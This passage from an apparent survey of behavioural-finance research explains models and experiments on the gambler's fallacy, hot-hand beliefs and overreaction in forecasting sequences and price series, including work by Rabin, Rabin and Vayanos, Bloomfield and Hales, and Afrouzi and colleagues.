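If every analyst is average, half will have one success and one failure over two years, a quarter will have two successes, and a quarter will have two failures. A believer with an urn of four who sees these results for a great many analysts expects mixed records from two thirds of average analysts, but from only half of good or bad ones. Since half of the records are mixed, the believer concludes that no analyst is average and that half are good and half bad. The error shrinks as the urn grows. With an urn of eight, the believer thinks that half of the analysts are not average, and with an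 urn of 20, a fifth.

Such an investor will pay for expertise that nobody has. The false belief also reinforces itself, because an investor who thinks talent varies widely will read too much into a new analyst's first year. The believer in the earlier example avoided that mistake only because they began with the right idea of how many analysts were good.

Hiring and firing can skew beliefs further. In another of Rabin's examples, all analysts succeed half the time, but a client with an urn of four suspects that some always succeed and some always fail. The client sees only the results of the analyst currently employed. If the client keeps every analyst for four years, the client comes to believe that about 4% always succeed and 4% always fail. If the client instead fires anyone who fails in both of the first two years, the share believed to always fail rises to about 11%, while the share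 believed to always succeed hardly changes. The client fires analysts who start badly before later successes can show that they are ordinary, but still sees the later failures of those who start well.

Rabin applied the same reasoning to the puzzle that Barberis and colleagues set out to explain. In his illustration, five of every seven companies do well half the time, one always does well and one never does. Investors watch a company for four periods and then move on to another, so at any moment they fall into four equal groups, which have seen none, one, two or three of the company's latest results. They believe that each company's results are drawn from an urn of four, and they have learned from many companies how common each type is. The table gives the average forecast across the four groups.

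| Company's latest results | Correct average forecast of another good result | Believers' average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One good result after a bad one | 53.6% | 47.3% |
| Two good results after a bad one | 59.1% | 54.9% |
| Three good results | 66.8% | 67.4% |

The investors expect too little after one or two good results and slightly too much after three. The regime-switching model produces the same combination of underreaction and overreaction, but here the overreaction is only 0.6 percentage points. Rabin acknowledges that the pattern depends on the numbers he chose and that he had no strong intuition that the law of small numbers should generate it. The example shows that one bias can produce both errors, but it is not evidence that this happens in real markets.

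### When the source itself may change

In the urn model an analyst's talent never changes. Rabin and Vayanos (2010), in *The Gambler’s and Hot-Hand Fallacies*, dropped that restriction and replaced the urn with a model of continuous quantities, such as a fund's yearly return. The return in period t is

sₜ = θₜ + εₜ,

where θₜ is a hidden state, here the average ability of the fund's managers, and εₜ is luck. Ability moves according to

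θₜ = ρθₜ₋₁ + (1 − ρ)(μ + ηₜ).

The number ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how much of this period's ability carries over to the next. If 20% of the managers leave each year, ρ is 0.8. The long-run average is μ, and ηₜ is a random term that reflects how much new managers differ in ability. Luck is really independent from one period to the next, but the investor believes that it reverses:

εₜ = ωₜ − αρ[εₜ₋₁ + δρεₜ₋₂ + (δρ)²εₜ₋₃ + …].

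Here ωₜ is unpredictable. The number α sets the strength of the gambler's fallacy, and δ sets how slowly the influence of older luck fades. Both effects weaken when ρ is small because the investor expects each manager's own luck to balance, so the luck of a manager who has left no longer affects the investor's forecast. Rabin and Vayanos estimate α at about 0.2 and δ at about 0.7 from the coin sequences that Rapoport and Budescu's participants invented.

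In this model, an investor who is sure that ability is constant and known shows only the gambler's fallacy. After one return 10 points above average, the investor expects the next to be 2 points below average. After two such returns, the investor expects the next to be 3.4 points below average, and after three, 4.4 points. The expected reversal grows with the streak, unlike in the model of Barberis and colleagues, where each further repeat makes a reversal seem less likely.

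Now suppose that managers don't differ in ability, so returns are independent, but the investor doesn't know this and learns from a very long record. An investor with no preconceptions ends up forecasting correctly, but from a false belief. Returns reverse less often than the investor expects from luck, and the best available explanation is that entirely new managers arrive every period (ρ equals zero). The gambler's fallacy then has no effect on the forecasts, because no manager has a past run of luck that the investor would expect to reverse.

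An investor who correctly believes that many managers stay from year to year makes worse forecasts than one who knows less. This investor cannot accept complete turnover, so he settles on the highest turnover that seems possible and adds a second false belief, that managers differ in ability. He can then interpret a run of good returns as a sign that better managers have recently joined. He still expects luck to reverse, but the expected reversal fades faster than the supposed change in ability, so his forecast is below average after a short good streak and above average after a long one.

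Rabin and Vayanos prove that the forecast turns but do not give a single length at which it does so. Their approximation for a weak gambler's fallacy allows a calculation. If ρ is now the lowest persistence that the investor considers possible, a return one point above average, k periods ago, changes the forecast by about

αρᵏ[(1 − ρ²)/(1 − ρ²δ) − δᵏ⁻¹].

The first term in the brackets comes from the belief that ability has changed, and the second from the belief that luck will reverse. Adding up the effects gives the forecast after a streak. The table shows this forecast for returns that are each 10 points above average, with α = 0.2 and δ = 0.7.

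| Good returns in a row | Forecast relative to average, if sure that ability is constant | Forecast relative to average, if sure only that ρ is at least 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 points | −0.2 points |
| 2 | −3.4 | −0.1 |
| 3 | −4.4 | +0.1 |
| 4 | −5.1 | +0.2 |
| 5 | −5.5 | +0.3 |

With these values the forecast turns between the second and third good return. If the investor were sure that ρ is at least 0.9, it would turn between the eighth and ninth. The turning point therefore depends on how stable people think the source is, and it need not be the same for coins, fund managers and share prices. The table also shows that the errors become small once the investor has had a long time to fit the false model to the data. In the approximation, a weaker gambler's fallacy (a smaller α) makes them smaller still but does not change the turning point.

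The beliefs behind these modest forecasts can still be badly wrong. Rabin and Vayanos consider an investor who sees a fund's return in excess of the market's once a year and is sure that ρ is at least 0.6. This excess return is pure luck, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The investor comes to believe that managers one standard deviation above average in ability beat those one standard deviation below by 7.3 points a year, when the true difference is zero. This is another example of fictitious variation, which the investor here attributes to turnover among managers. It may help explain why people pay for active funds that on average do worse than cheap index funds.

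The model is less successful at explaining why money tends to flow into funds that have recently done well. In its basic form, it implies that investors first withdraw money after a good return, because they expect luck to reverse, and add money only later. Rabin and Vayanos can remove the withdrawal by adding the plausible assumption that investors already believe strongly in differences between managers before they look at any fund's record.

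They also sketch how prices would behave if such investors dominated a market. If a company's dividends were independent, its stock price would underreact to short runs of high dividends and overreact to long ones, much as in the model of Barberis and colleagues. Returns would show momentum over short periods and reversal over long ones. Jin and Peng later built a full market model based on the law of small numbers.

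Real sequences are often not independent, and the theory makes a separate prediction for them. When ability changes and the changes persist, the investor overestimates how large they are and underestimates how long they last. The investor then usually reacts too little to short streaks, too much to longer ones and too little again to very long ones. An experiment might therefore find only one of these errors because it used streaks of only one length.

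### Experience as a rival explanation

Some psychologists think that people learn the two expectations from two kinds of experience. Many natural processes resemble drawing cards from a deck without replacement, where each red card drawn makes a black one more likely. Human performance is often streaky, because confidence, practice and fatigue last for a while. On this view, people apply sensible expectations where they do not hold, and need not misunderstand chance in general.

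People who watch a fair coin only briefly can get the wrong idea of how common long streaks are. Rao and Hastie describe an argument by Hahn and Warren about waiting times. On average it takes 30 tosses to see four heads in a row, but only 16 to see two heads followed by two tails, although any four given tosses are equally likely to produce either pattern. Someone who watches 20 tosses has a 75% chance of seeing the mixed pattern at least once and a 48% chance of seeing the four heads. If people remember which patterns have turned up but not how often, long streaks will seem rarer than they are.

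A study of casino betting by Croson and Sundali, cited by Rabin and Vayanos, gives this view some support. Roulette players avoided colors that had come up often but raised their bets after winning. The colors and a player's wins and losses are equally random, so a theory based only on the idea that randomness should look balanced has to explain why the same people treat them so differently. Rabin and Vayanos reply that people know how a wheel works but can imagine that human skill, or something like it, varies over time.

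The two explanations overlap. In both, expectations depend on what people think is producing the sequence, and the imaginary urn could itself be a habit that people learn from real urns. The evidence in Rao and Hastie's review of earlier research leans toward some kind of learning. Very young children mostly expect streaks to continue, and the gambler's fallacy first appears in elementary school and peaks among college students. The explanations make different predictions when a person and a machine have the same known success rate. People should still expect more continuation from the person if human performance is special, but not if uncertainty about the rate is what matters.

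### Holding the success rate constant

Rao and Hastie designed their experiments around this point. They noted that earlier studies had usually compared a coin or wheel with a known rate to an athlete or salesman with an unknown or changing one, so nobody could tell which difference mattered. They had online participants in the United States watch sequences of eight outcomes and predict the ninth. Some participants saw red and blue balls drawn from a bingo cage, with each ball put back before the next draw. Others saw quarterly rises and falls in an investment analyst's portfolio or a company's stock price. The sequences of interest ended in streaks of two to seven identical outcomes.

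When participants knew nothing about the success rate, they thought longer streaks were more likely to continue, whether the source was a bingo cage, a stock or an analyst. Among the 144 people who gave probabilities, each additional outcome in the streak raised the stated chance of another by about 5 percentage points. Estimates for the bingo cage were about 10 points lower than those for the stock but rose at a similar rate. Estimates for the analyst did not differ significantly from those for either the cage or the stock, which is evidence against the idea that people expect streaks mainly from human performers.

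Rao and Hastie then told new participants that each outcome came up exactly half the time. For the bingo cage, the average estimated chance of a repeat now stayed below 50% at every streak length. For the analyst and the stock, it still rose above 50% once the streak reached four. Another 301 people chose between predicting a repeat and predicting a reversal. For the bingo cage, only 20 to 30% predicted a repeat, regardless of streak length. For the analyst and the stock, the share rose to about half by a streak of five.

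Knowing the rate therefore led participants to commit the gambler's fallacy for the machine, as the law of small numbers implies, but they still treated the three sources differently. Rao and Hastie believe that participants trusted the stated 50% less when it described an analyst or a company, and kept revising it as the streak grew. They consider Rabin's account the most principled explanation of the whole pattern, but say its main gap is that it doesn't predict how firmly people will believe in the rate of an unfamiliar source. Until someone measures that belief separately, the account can explain almost any expectation of a streak by assuming that people doubted the rate. Participants also earned a flat fee, so careless answers didn't reduce their pay.

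People who had read that a company's stock price rose in exactly half of all quarters still expected a run of four or more to continue, on average. But when they had to choose, most predicted a reversal after shorter streaks. The theory predicts this shift from expecting reversals to expecting continuation as streaks get longer.

### Beliefs that no process could justify

The contradictory answers about runs of heads that Benjamin and colleagues collected are a problem for both formal models, which assume consistent reasoning. Their two experiments, one with shoppers in Pittsburgh and one with students at Berkeley, also tested the models in other ways and produced new estimates of α, the strength of the fallacy. The estimates ranged from 0.02 to 0.16, all below the 0.2 that Rabin and Vayanos had inferred from made-up sequences. In two of the four sets of answers, the estimate was not statistically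 distinguishable from zero.

The result hardest to reconcile with the models came from questions about randomly chosen flips. Benjamin and colleagues asked the students to consider sets of ten, a thousand or a million flips, and to say how often a randomly chosen flip would be a head if one, two or five other randomly chosen flips in the set were heads. For sets of ten, the average answers were 46%, 41% and 37%, almost the same as after streaks of one, two and five heads. The answers for a thousand and a million flips were nearly identical.

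Such beliefs are at least possible for ten flips, but not for a million. If ten balls, five marked heads and five tails, are drawn from an urn without replacement, a head in one position leaves a 44% chance of a head in any other. An answer of 46% after one head implies a correlation of −0.08 between any two flips. The average correlation can be as low as −1/9 among ten flips, but it cannot fall below about minus one millionth among a million, because that many flips cannot all strongly offset one another. People seem to want balance in whatever small group of outcomes they are looking at, wherever those outcomes come from.

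The models also imply that the fallacy should work backward. If people treat coin flips like balls drawn from an urn without replacement, a later head should make them expect an earlier tail as strongly as an earlier head makes them expect a later tail. Benjamin and colleagues found no sign that later flips affected guesses about earlier ones in the bets they offered the shoppers. However, the data were noisy, and the difference between the two directions was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, people may think of chance as a force that corrects past results, which an urn model cannot represent.

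These findings weaken the details of the models more than their central idea. The models best describe an investor who looks at a stock's last few results and forecasts the next one. Their conclusions about what investors will believe after studying thousands of outcomes are less plausible, because they require people to apply one false theory consistently to all of the evidence. Perceiving fictitious variation after two years of results requires much less consistency than the turning points in Rabin and Vayanos's model, which assume that the investor has already fitted the theory to a very long history.

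## Experiments: guessing the next step of an up-or-down sequence

In the regime-switching model, people think a reversal is less likely each time a streak grows, whereas people who believe in the law of small numbers think it is more likely, unless they are unsure about the source of the sequence.

This is hard to test with real earnings, because nobody knows exactly what process produces them and investors rarely write down their forecasts. In a laboratory, the experimenter chooses the process and can ask for a forecast after every sequence.

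### Pricing a bet on the ninth step

Bloomfield and Hales (2002) ran the best-known test of the regime-switching theory in *Predicting the next step of a random walk*. They pointed out that several psychological theories are consistent with regime beliefs but also with contrary predictions. They showed MBA students 16 graphs, each of a series of eight up or down moves of equal size, and told them that each series was a random walk in which ups and downs were equally likely.

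The students gave their forecasts as prices. Each student owned a bet that paid 100 if the next step went up and nothing if it went down, and named the price at which they would sell it back. The experimenters then drew a random number between 0 and 100. If it was higher than the student's price, the student sold the bet for the number drawn. Otherwise the student kept the bet.

This procedure, called the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, gives people a reason to be honest. Someone who thinks the series has a 60% chance of rising should value the bet at 60. If they name 50 and the number is 55, they give up a bet worth 60 for only 55. If they name 70 and the number is 65, they keep a bet worth 60 when they could have had 65. Naming 60 avoids both mistakes if the person is indifferent to risk.

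Bloomfield and Hales measured each student's reaction by how far the price was from 50. The reaction is positive if the price implies that the last step will probably be repeated, and negative if it implies a reversal. Eight of the graphs were mirror images of the other eight, with rises and falls swapped. This removes the effect of a general dislike of risk. A student who prices every bet 10 points too low will seem to expect a reversal on one graph and a continuation on its mirror image, and the two cancel out.

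After sequences with few reversals, the average reaction was +11.2, as if the students thought the last step had a 61% chance of being repeated. After sequences with many reversals, it was −6.9. The students therefore expected trending series to keep trending and alternating series to keep alternating, as the regime-switching theory implies. Bloomfield and Hales concluded that this experiment and a second one strongly supported the existence of regime-shifting beliefs.

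Under the law of small numbers, people who accept that a series is a random walk should expect a long streak to end. The theory can explain the +11.2 only if the students did not fully believe what Bloomfield and Hales had told them.

The students also had little reason to think hard. If the true chance is 50%, naming the correct price of 50 earns 62.5 points on average, and naming 61.2 earns 61.9. An error of that size, which was the average in the experiment, therefore reduced the expected payment for a graph by about 1%.

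### Sequences that did not look random

Asparouhova, Hertzel and Lemmon thought the students had good reason for doubt, and said so in a 2005 draft of the paper they published in 2009 as *Inference from Streaks in Random Outcomes*. Half of the 16 sequences had at most one reversal. A random sequence has so few reversals only 6.25% of the time, so a set of 16 should contain about one. If a computer had drawn all 16 independently, the chance of getting eight or more such sequences would have been about two in a million.

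A little doubt that a series is random is enough to produce reactions of the size Bloomfield and Hales found. Suppose a student is 95% sure that a series is a random walk, but thinks there is a 5% chance that it comes from a process that repeats its last step 80% of the time. Eight steps in the same direction are 1.6⁷, or about 27, times as likely under that process as under a random walk. By Bayes' theorem, the student should then give the repeating process a 59% chance and put the probability of another repeat at 68%. After a sequence with one reversal, the probability of a repeat should be 58%. The sequences with few reversals had four shapes, one with no reversals and three with one, so this student's average reaction to them would be about +10.

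A student who reasons correctly but slightly distrusts the experimenter could therefore give nearly the same answers as one who holds the false beliefs described in the model. The graphs with many reversals raise the same problem, because the chance of six or seven reversals is also 6.25%.

Asparouhova and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original sequences and 62 participants, and found only weak effects. They then ran a version with 43 participants and truly random sequences. The average reaction after few reversals was now −5.8, meaning that participants expected the last step to reverse, as the law of small numbers predicts for people who believe the source is a fair coin.

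This change of sign is the strongest evidence that the choice of sequences mattered in the original experiment. But it does not show why, because the two versions differed in more than believability. Bloomfield and Hales defined "few reversals" as fewer than three. Of the 29 equally likely patterns that qualify, 21 have two reversals, but none of the hand-picked sequences did. If Asparouhova and colleagues used the same definition, most of their few-reversal sequences had more reversals than any in the original few-reversal group. Participants may have reacted differently because they trusted the experimenter more or because they saw milder trends.

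A cleaner test would show all participants the same few orderly sequences, mixed with random sequences for one group and with additional orderly sequences for a second group. If distrust is the explanation, the second group should expect more continuation in the shared sequences than the first group does.

### When nobody explains the process

Investors do not get a description of the process behind a company's earnings, so Asparouhova and colleagues also ran a treatment in which they showed 47 participants 50 sequences each without saying how the sequences arose. As the streak at the end of a sequence grew, participants expected a reversal more strongly, up to a streak of four or five steps. The regime-switching theory predicts that this expectation weakens as the streak grows.

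In the 2005 draft, forecasts showed some sign of turning toward continuation after longer streaks, as the law of small numbers predicts when people are unsure about the source, but the turn was not statistically significant. The design made it hard to detect because a random sequence ends in a streak of six or more only one time in 32, so a participant who saw 50 sequences would meet one or two. Random sequences avoid the suspicion that hand-picked ones arouse, but they contain few of the long streaks for which the two theories' predictions differ most from those of a simple gambler's fallacy.

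Asparouhova and colleagues make a firmer claim in the published paper. They report that participants were more likely to expect a reversal after short streaks and a continuation after long ones, which is the full pattern in Rabin's model. They also added a structural comparison, in which they found the parameter values that brought each model closest to participants' answers and then compared how well the two models fit. Rabin's model fit better.

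Another treatment in the published paper varied how random the process seemed to participants. The more random they thought it was, the more often they predicted that a streak would end. This result matters more for Rabin's theory than the comparison of fit because it tests the proposed cause, which is how sure people are about the source. A better fit shows only that one set of equations describes these answers more closely than another.

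*Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases*, Benjamin's 2019 survey of research on such errors, barely discusses the regime-switching model, on the grounds that its core assumption does not fit neatly with the evidence on how people think about independent sequences. That is a fair reading of these experiments, but the model can still be defended. Barberis and colleagues were describing beliefs about company earnings, which most investors do not regard as coin tosses. Regime beliefs among people who have just been told that a series is random would be strong evidence for the theory, but their absence is weaker evidence against it, because the same people might well see regimes in a company's profits. The treatment in which participants received no description of the series answers part of this defense, though they still saw abstract sequences that were not tied to a company.

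### The same graphs in Singapore

In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Bao, Corgnet and colleagues (2022) repeated the original experiment two decades later with 81 undergraduates at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. They report that the original had 38 participants. They used the same 16 sequences and pricing mechanism, and told participants that the process worked like flipping a fair coin. The table shows the average reaction to each of the eight shapes, combining each sequence with its mirror image.

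| Reversals in the sequence | Average reaction | Average for the group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +15.0 | |
| 1 | −7.2 | |
| 1 | +1.3 | |
| 1 | +10.6 | Few reversals: +4.9 |
| 3 | +7.5 | |
| 4 | +1.4 | Moderate: +4.4 |
| 6 | −3.4 | |
| 7 | +1.3 | Many reversals: −1.0 |

Bao and colleagues regard this as a successful replication. The effect runs in the same direction as in the original but is much smaller, with a gap between few and many reversals of about 6 points instead of 18. The average after many reversals is not distinguishable from zero, so the Singapore students showed no clear tendency to expect alternation to continue. The 6-point gap falls just short of the usual 5% level of significance in a regression that allows for similarities among one person's answers and among answers in the same round, although it is highly significant in simpler rank tests.

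Three of the shapes have exactly one reversal, yet the reactions to them range from −7.2 to +10.6, a wider spread than the gap between the group averages. Participants must therefore have responded to more than the number of reversals. In the regime-switching theory, the timing of a reversal also matters. With the probabilities from the earlier example, its investor puts the chance of a repeat at about 55% if the single reversal came at the second step and 45% if it came at the eighth. Rabin's theory would also distinguish these cases, because the first sequence ends in a streak of seven and the second in a streak of one.

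With eight shapes, and only two in the group with many reversals, a researcher cannot separate the effect of the reversal rate from the effects of the final streak and the position of the last reversal. Adding participants would not fix this. The replication shows that people in another country, two decades later, respond to these graphs in roughly the same way. Because it used the same graphs, it cannot resolve the objection that they look suspicious.

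The instructions may have added to the suspicion. Bao and colleagues told participants that random walks almost always contain stretches with recognizable patterns, and that these patterns can change greatly at any time. Both statements are true, and the instructions also said that past outcomes do not help predict future ones. But someone who reads this might reasonably conclude that a series has regimes.

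Participants were also split in ways the averages don't show. About 57% of the students leaned toward continuation on fewer than half of the graphs, and 25% did so on more than half, yet the average reaction over all the graphs was +3.3. A minority with strong expectations of continuation seems to have pulled the average up. The 57% figure probably overstates the share who expected reversals, because a price of exactly 50 appears to have counted as not leaning toward continuation.

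### Telling people how a sequence arises

All sides in this dispute assume that a description of the process changes people's forecasts. The individual answers in Rao and Hastie's experiments are the best measure of this effect. When people knew nothing about the mix of balls in the bingo cage, 20% of them gave a streak a lower chance of continuing as it grew longer, compared with 54% when they knew that the cage held 50 red and 50 blue balls.

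In another pair of experiments, Rao and Hastie told participants that the rate was one of three equally likely values. Participants then expected longer streaks to continue, even for the bingo cage. They generally expected reversals only when the source was a machine with a single known rate of 50%. This supports the view that the gambler's fallacy depends on certainty about the rate, and that a mechanical source is not enough to produce it.

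These results conflict with those from the treatment in which Asparouhova and colleagues did not describe the process. Their participants increasingly expected reversals as streaks grew to four or five. In Rao and Hastie's experiment, participants who gave probabilities without knowing the rate already expected continuation, on average, after a streak of three. Experience within the experiment may explain some of the difference. After several dozen random sequences, people can see that ups and downs are about equally common, and may become as sure of the rate as if told. Rao and Hastie showed only 18 sequences and, like Bloomfield and Hales, chose them rather than generating them randomly. Three of the 18 ended in streaks of five or more, whereas chance would produce about one.

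Predictions also depend on whether people are asked to choose an outcome or give a probability. Among people who did not know the rate, Rao and Hastie found that the share predicting a repeat was 11 to 14 percentage points lower when they had to choose between a repeat and a reversal than when they gave a probability. In every experiment that asked for a choice, participants leaned strongly toward reversal after streaks of one or two, whatever the source of the sequence. Rao and Hastie suspect that a numerical scale reminds people of the stated rate, while people who have to choose answer more intuitively.

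*Factors Affecting Perceptions of Random Events* (Bradley, 2024) tested the effect of the question's form by asking the same people in two ways. In the online experiment, 201 participants saw sequences of 14 tosses of a simulated fair coin and knew that the tosses were independent. In some rounds they bet on the 15th toss, with slightly different payoffs for heads and tails so that a bet could reveal a real belief. In others they estimated how often heads would come next, and earned more the closer they were to the true frequency. Participants saw the past tosses sometimes as a string of letters and sometimes as a graph like those of Bloomfield and Hales.

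The same participants showed the gambler's fallacy in their bets but leaned toward the hot hand in their frequency estimates. Whether they saw letters or a graph made no significant difference. A person with one consistent belief about the coin could not do both, since the best bet follows from the probability. Bradley finds that the bets fit the model of Rabin and Vayanos for someone who is sure that the coin is fair, while the frequency estimates fit it only in part and imply doubt that the coin is fair. On that reading, people who have heard that a coin is fair may use that information when they bet and disregard it when they estimate frequencies.

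Bradley's experiment does not settle which question leads to which error. Bradley adapted the frequency questions from Benjamin and colleagues, who found the gambler's fallacy with their version. Low stakes may be part of the problem, since a participant in Bradley's experiment who estimated 40% instead of 50% lost about a third of a cent.

Bloomfield and Hales disagree with Asparouhova and colleagues, but the form of the question probably doesn't explain why, because both groups asked for numerical judgments. Applying either result to investors is risky, however, because investors more often have to choose between buying and selling than state a probability.

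### Doubt without bias

Reasonable doubt may explain other evidence as well as the reactions of the Cornell students. Dorst (2024), in *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy*, argues that people who reason correctly but start out unsure how a process works will show most of the patterns in these experiments. Such a person considers that the process may be steady, with the same chance at every step, "switchy", so that a streak makes a reversal more likely, or "sticky", so that a streak makes another repeat more likely. Their forecast is an average over the three possibilities, weighted by how probable each now seems.

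Dorst shows that when the process is in fact steady, the data are stronger evidence against a sticky process than against a switchy one, so the two possibilities do not cancel out. Both kinds of process differ more from a fair coin as a streak grows. But a switchy process tends to end streaks early, and so returns to behaving like a coin, while a sticky process prolongs them. Sequences from a switchy process therefore look more like random ones. A person who watches a fair coin will learn that it is not sticky before learning that it is not switchy, and in the meantime will lean toward expecting reversals.

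This account explains why people expect alternation after a series that has alternated a lot, as Bloomfield and Hales found. It can also explain the opposite reaction to truly random sequences. Few reversals make a sticky process more likely, but a long final streak also makes a reversal more likely under the switchy process, so the forecast can go either way depending on the person's prior beliefs. Like Rabin's theory, the account is therefore hard to refute unless researchers measure those beliefs.

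One objection is that experimenters often tell participants that the process is independent. Dorst replies that someone who really knew this would also know that a streak does not make a reversal likelier, so anyone who expects a reversal either does not know that the process is independent or is not using that knowledge. Even coins tossed and caught by hand are not quite independent, since they land on the side that started face up about 51% of the time. This defense is convincing for the hand-picked graphs, which participants had good reason to distrust. It is less convincing for participants who knew that a bingo cage held equal numbers of two colors and had to answer questions about the procedure correctly before starting.

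The evidence in this dispute also comes from small and unusual groups of people. In a survey that Benjamin describes, a representative sample of Germans answered a nearly identical question about the chance of heads after eight tosses that ended in three heads. About 60% correctly answered 50%, while 21% gave a lower figure and 9% a higher one. The gambler's fallacy was therefore the more common mistake, but most people made neither, whereas both theories describe the typical investor as biased.

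People might answer differently if the stakes were higher, and outside the laboratory they risk their own money. *Individual reaction to past performance sequences* tests the same two theories on individual customers in a sports betting market.

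## Experiments: forecasting and trading on price series

Bloomfield and Hales used graphs that moved by the same amount at every step, so participants could react only to the direction of each move. In real markets, investors also see how far a price has moved. A stock can fall on five days out of eight and still end higher than it began. Someone who expects the most common direction to continue will then predict a fall, while someone who expects the overall trend to continue will predict a rise.

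Forecasts may also depend on whether people see prices or returns. If returns are independent and average close to zero, the latest price is the best forecast of the next price, but the latest return does not help predict the next one.

### Selling after rises, and following trends

Andreassen and Kraus (1990), in *Judgmental extrapolation and the salience of change*, tested people on forecasting and simulated investing. In the investment tasks, as Barberis and colleagues describe them, undergraduates with no training in finance watched a series of prices and could trade at each price before the next one appeared. The series were rescaled real stock prices, sometimes with an added trend, and the students' trades did not affect the prices. The students generally sold after rises and bought after falls, even when the series was a random walk, but they did so less when the series seemed to have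 a trend.

Andreassen and Kraus explain both reactions with a model based on exponential smoothing, a forecasting method that keeps a running average of past values and can add a trend to it. Suppose a price has stood at 100 for a while and jumps to 110. A forecaster who averages the new price equally with the old estimate expects 105 and would sell. A forecaster who also adds a trend of 10 points expects 115 and would buy. In this model, people give more weight to the trend when the changes stand out. In the two investment studies, participants became more likely to buy after rises and sell after falls when they had seen more changes of a similar kind, when the changes varied little, and when the average change was large.

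A statistician would also be more confident of a trend under those conditions. The usual test statistic is the average change times the square root of the number of changes, divided by the standard deviation of the changes. With an average rise of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, this is 1 after four changes and 2 after sixteen. So the students' shift toward following trends was not in itself an error, especially since some of the series did have trends. They had no basis in the data for selling after rises on random walks, but doing so cost them nothing on average, because the next change was equally likely to be up or down.

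By contrast, participants in De Bondt's classroom experiments, published in 1993, forecast a larger change in price after a series of rises than after a series of falls, according to Barberis and colleagues. The experiments used stock prices from unnamed periods. According to the *Internet Appendix* by Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues, 27 people saw 48 past values and forecast the series 7 and 13 periods ahead.

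The two results are compatible. Andreassen and Kraus's students reacted to the latest price and could trade again as soon as the next one appeared, while De Bondt's participants looked at a long record and forecast well into the future. Someone who sells after a sudden jump may still expect a stock that has risen over a long period to end up higher. Selling also differs from forecasting, because a person may sell simply to secure a gain.

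Harvey and Reimers (2012), in *Trend damping*, found that forecasters flatten steep trends but exaggerate shallow ones. They conclude that people have adapted to the rates of growth and decline typical of their surroundings. On that account, a forecaster could expect too little from a stock that has doubled in a year and too much from one that has crept upward, even without any belief about streaks. Lawrence and Makridakis (1989), in *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*, gave 350 MBA students 18 series that differed in trend, randomness and graphical presentation. Trend and presentation affected the students' forecasts differently from those of a simple regression, while randomness affected both similarly. The students widened their margins of error too little when a series was noisier.

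### How much of the latest value people expect to last

In most of these experiments, the series came from real markets or followed a smooth path, so it is hard to say how large the errors were. Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Overreaction in Expectations*, could measure them because they generated the series themselves. They used an autoregressive process, in which each value depends partly on the one before:

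xₜ₊₁ = (1 − ρ)μ + ρxₜ + εₜ₊₁.

Here xₜ is the current value, μ is the long-run average and ε is a random shock. The persistence ρ is the share of the current value's distance from the average that carries over to the next period. The values are independent when ρ is 0 and follow a random walk when ρ is 1.

In the main experiment of their 2021 draft, Afrouzi and colleagues recruited 207 people across the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They assigned each person a process with one of six values of ρ, a long-run average of 0, and shocks with a standard deviation of 20. Participants saw 40 past values on a graph and were told only that these came from a "stable random process". In each of 40 rounds, they forecast the next two values and then saw one new value. A perfect forecast earned 100 points, and one that missed by 20 or more earned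 none.

To find out how persistent participants thought a series was, Afrouzi and colleagues fitted the line

forecast = c + ρˢ × latest value

to all the one-period forecasts made at each level of ρ. The slope ρˢ is the persistence that the forecasts imply. If participants forecast as well as possible, it equals ρ. The last two columns of the table show what the slopes mean for a forecast after a value of 40, leaving out the constant c.

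| True persistence | Persistence implied by forecasts | Best forecast after 40 | Participants' forecast after 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent values) | 0.45 | 0 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 8 | 25 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 16 | 31 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 24 | 34 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 32 | 36 |
| 1 (random walk) | 0.99 | 40 | 40 |

Participants reacted about correctly to the level of a random walk and made their largest errors when the values were independent. Afrouzi and colleagues call these errors overreaction, because the forecasts respond more to the latest value than the best forecasts would. A shortage of data does not explain the errors, since a standard regression on the same past values estimates the persistence roughly correctly. Reimers and Harvey found the same pattern in 2011, in a study with 2,434 participants according to the *Internet Appendix*.

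### One stock seen as prices or as returns

If a stock's returns are independent, a chart of its returns resembles the series with a persistence of 0, and a chart of its price resembles the random walk. After a value of 40 in the zero-persistence series, the average participant expected 18, which is a move back toward the series' average, but not far enough. A researcher who recorded only the direction of the next step would count this forecast as an expected reversal. But if the values are returns, the participant is extrapolating, because they expect another good return after a good one.

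The slope of 0.99 for the random walk shows that participants forecast a value close to the latest one, but it does not measure how they reacted to the latest change. A further regression in the *Internet Appendix* relates each forecast to the five most recent values. Rewritten in terms of changes, its coefficients imply that participants expected about 16% of the latest change in the random walk to continue. After a flat spell and then a rise of 20, they would forecast a further rise of about 3. After four rises of 20 in a row, the same coefficients imply a forecast of almost no further change, though this figure combines several imprecise estimates.

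When values were independent, by contrast, a streak strengthened participants' expectation that it would continue. The regression for these series implies a forecast of 9 after one value of 20 preceded by average values, and about 13 after five consecutive values of 20.

These figures suggest that investors looking at a chart of returns will extrapolate nearly three times as strongly as those looking at a chart of prices (45% against 16%), although both charts contain the same information. This is an inference, because the figures come from separate groups of people who looked at abstract series. A direct test would use the same stock in both formats and convert all the forecasts into returns.

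### Why the error is largest when the past matters least

In Afrouzi and colleagues' explanation, people are unsure of the long-run average and rely too much on the latest value to estimate it. The best forecast of the next value is ρxₜ + (1 − ρ)μ. Suppose the true average is 0, but a forecaster estimates it as a fraction w of the latest value. The forecast becomes

[ρ + (1 − ρ)w] × xₜ,

which is too high by (1 − ρ)w for each unit of xₜ. In a random walk this error disappears, because nothing pulls the series toward an average and the forecaster does not need to estimate one. With independent values, the forecast consists entirely of the estimated average, so the error is largest.

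Calculated from the table, w lies between about 0.45 and 0.63 for every series except the random walk. A forecaster who put the average halfway between its true value and the latest observation would therefore make errors much like the participants'.

Afrouzi and colleagues derive w from a trade-off between effort and precision. The latest value comes to mind without effort and serves as a first guess at the average. Considering earlier values improves the guess, but greater precision takes more effort. The effort is most worthwhile when persistence is low, because the average then matters most to the forecast. This fits the finding that w was smallest, at 0.45, for independent values. The smaller w reduces the errors at low persistence but does not reverse the overall pattern.

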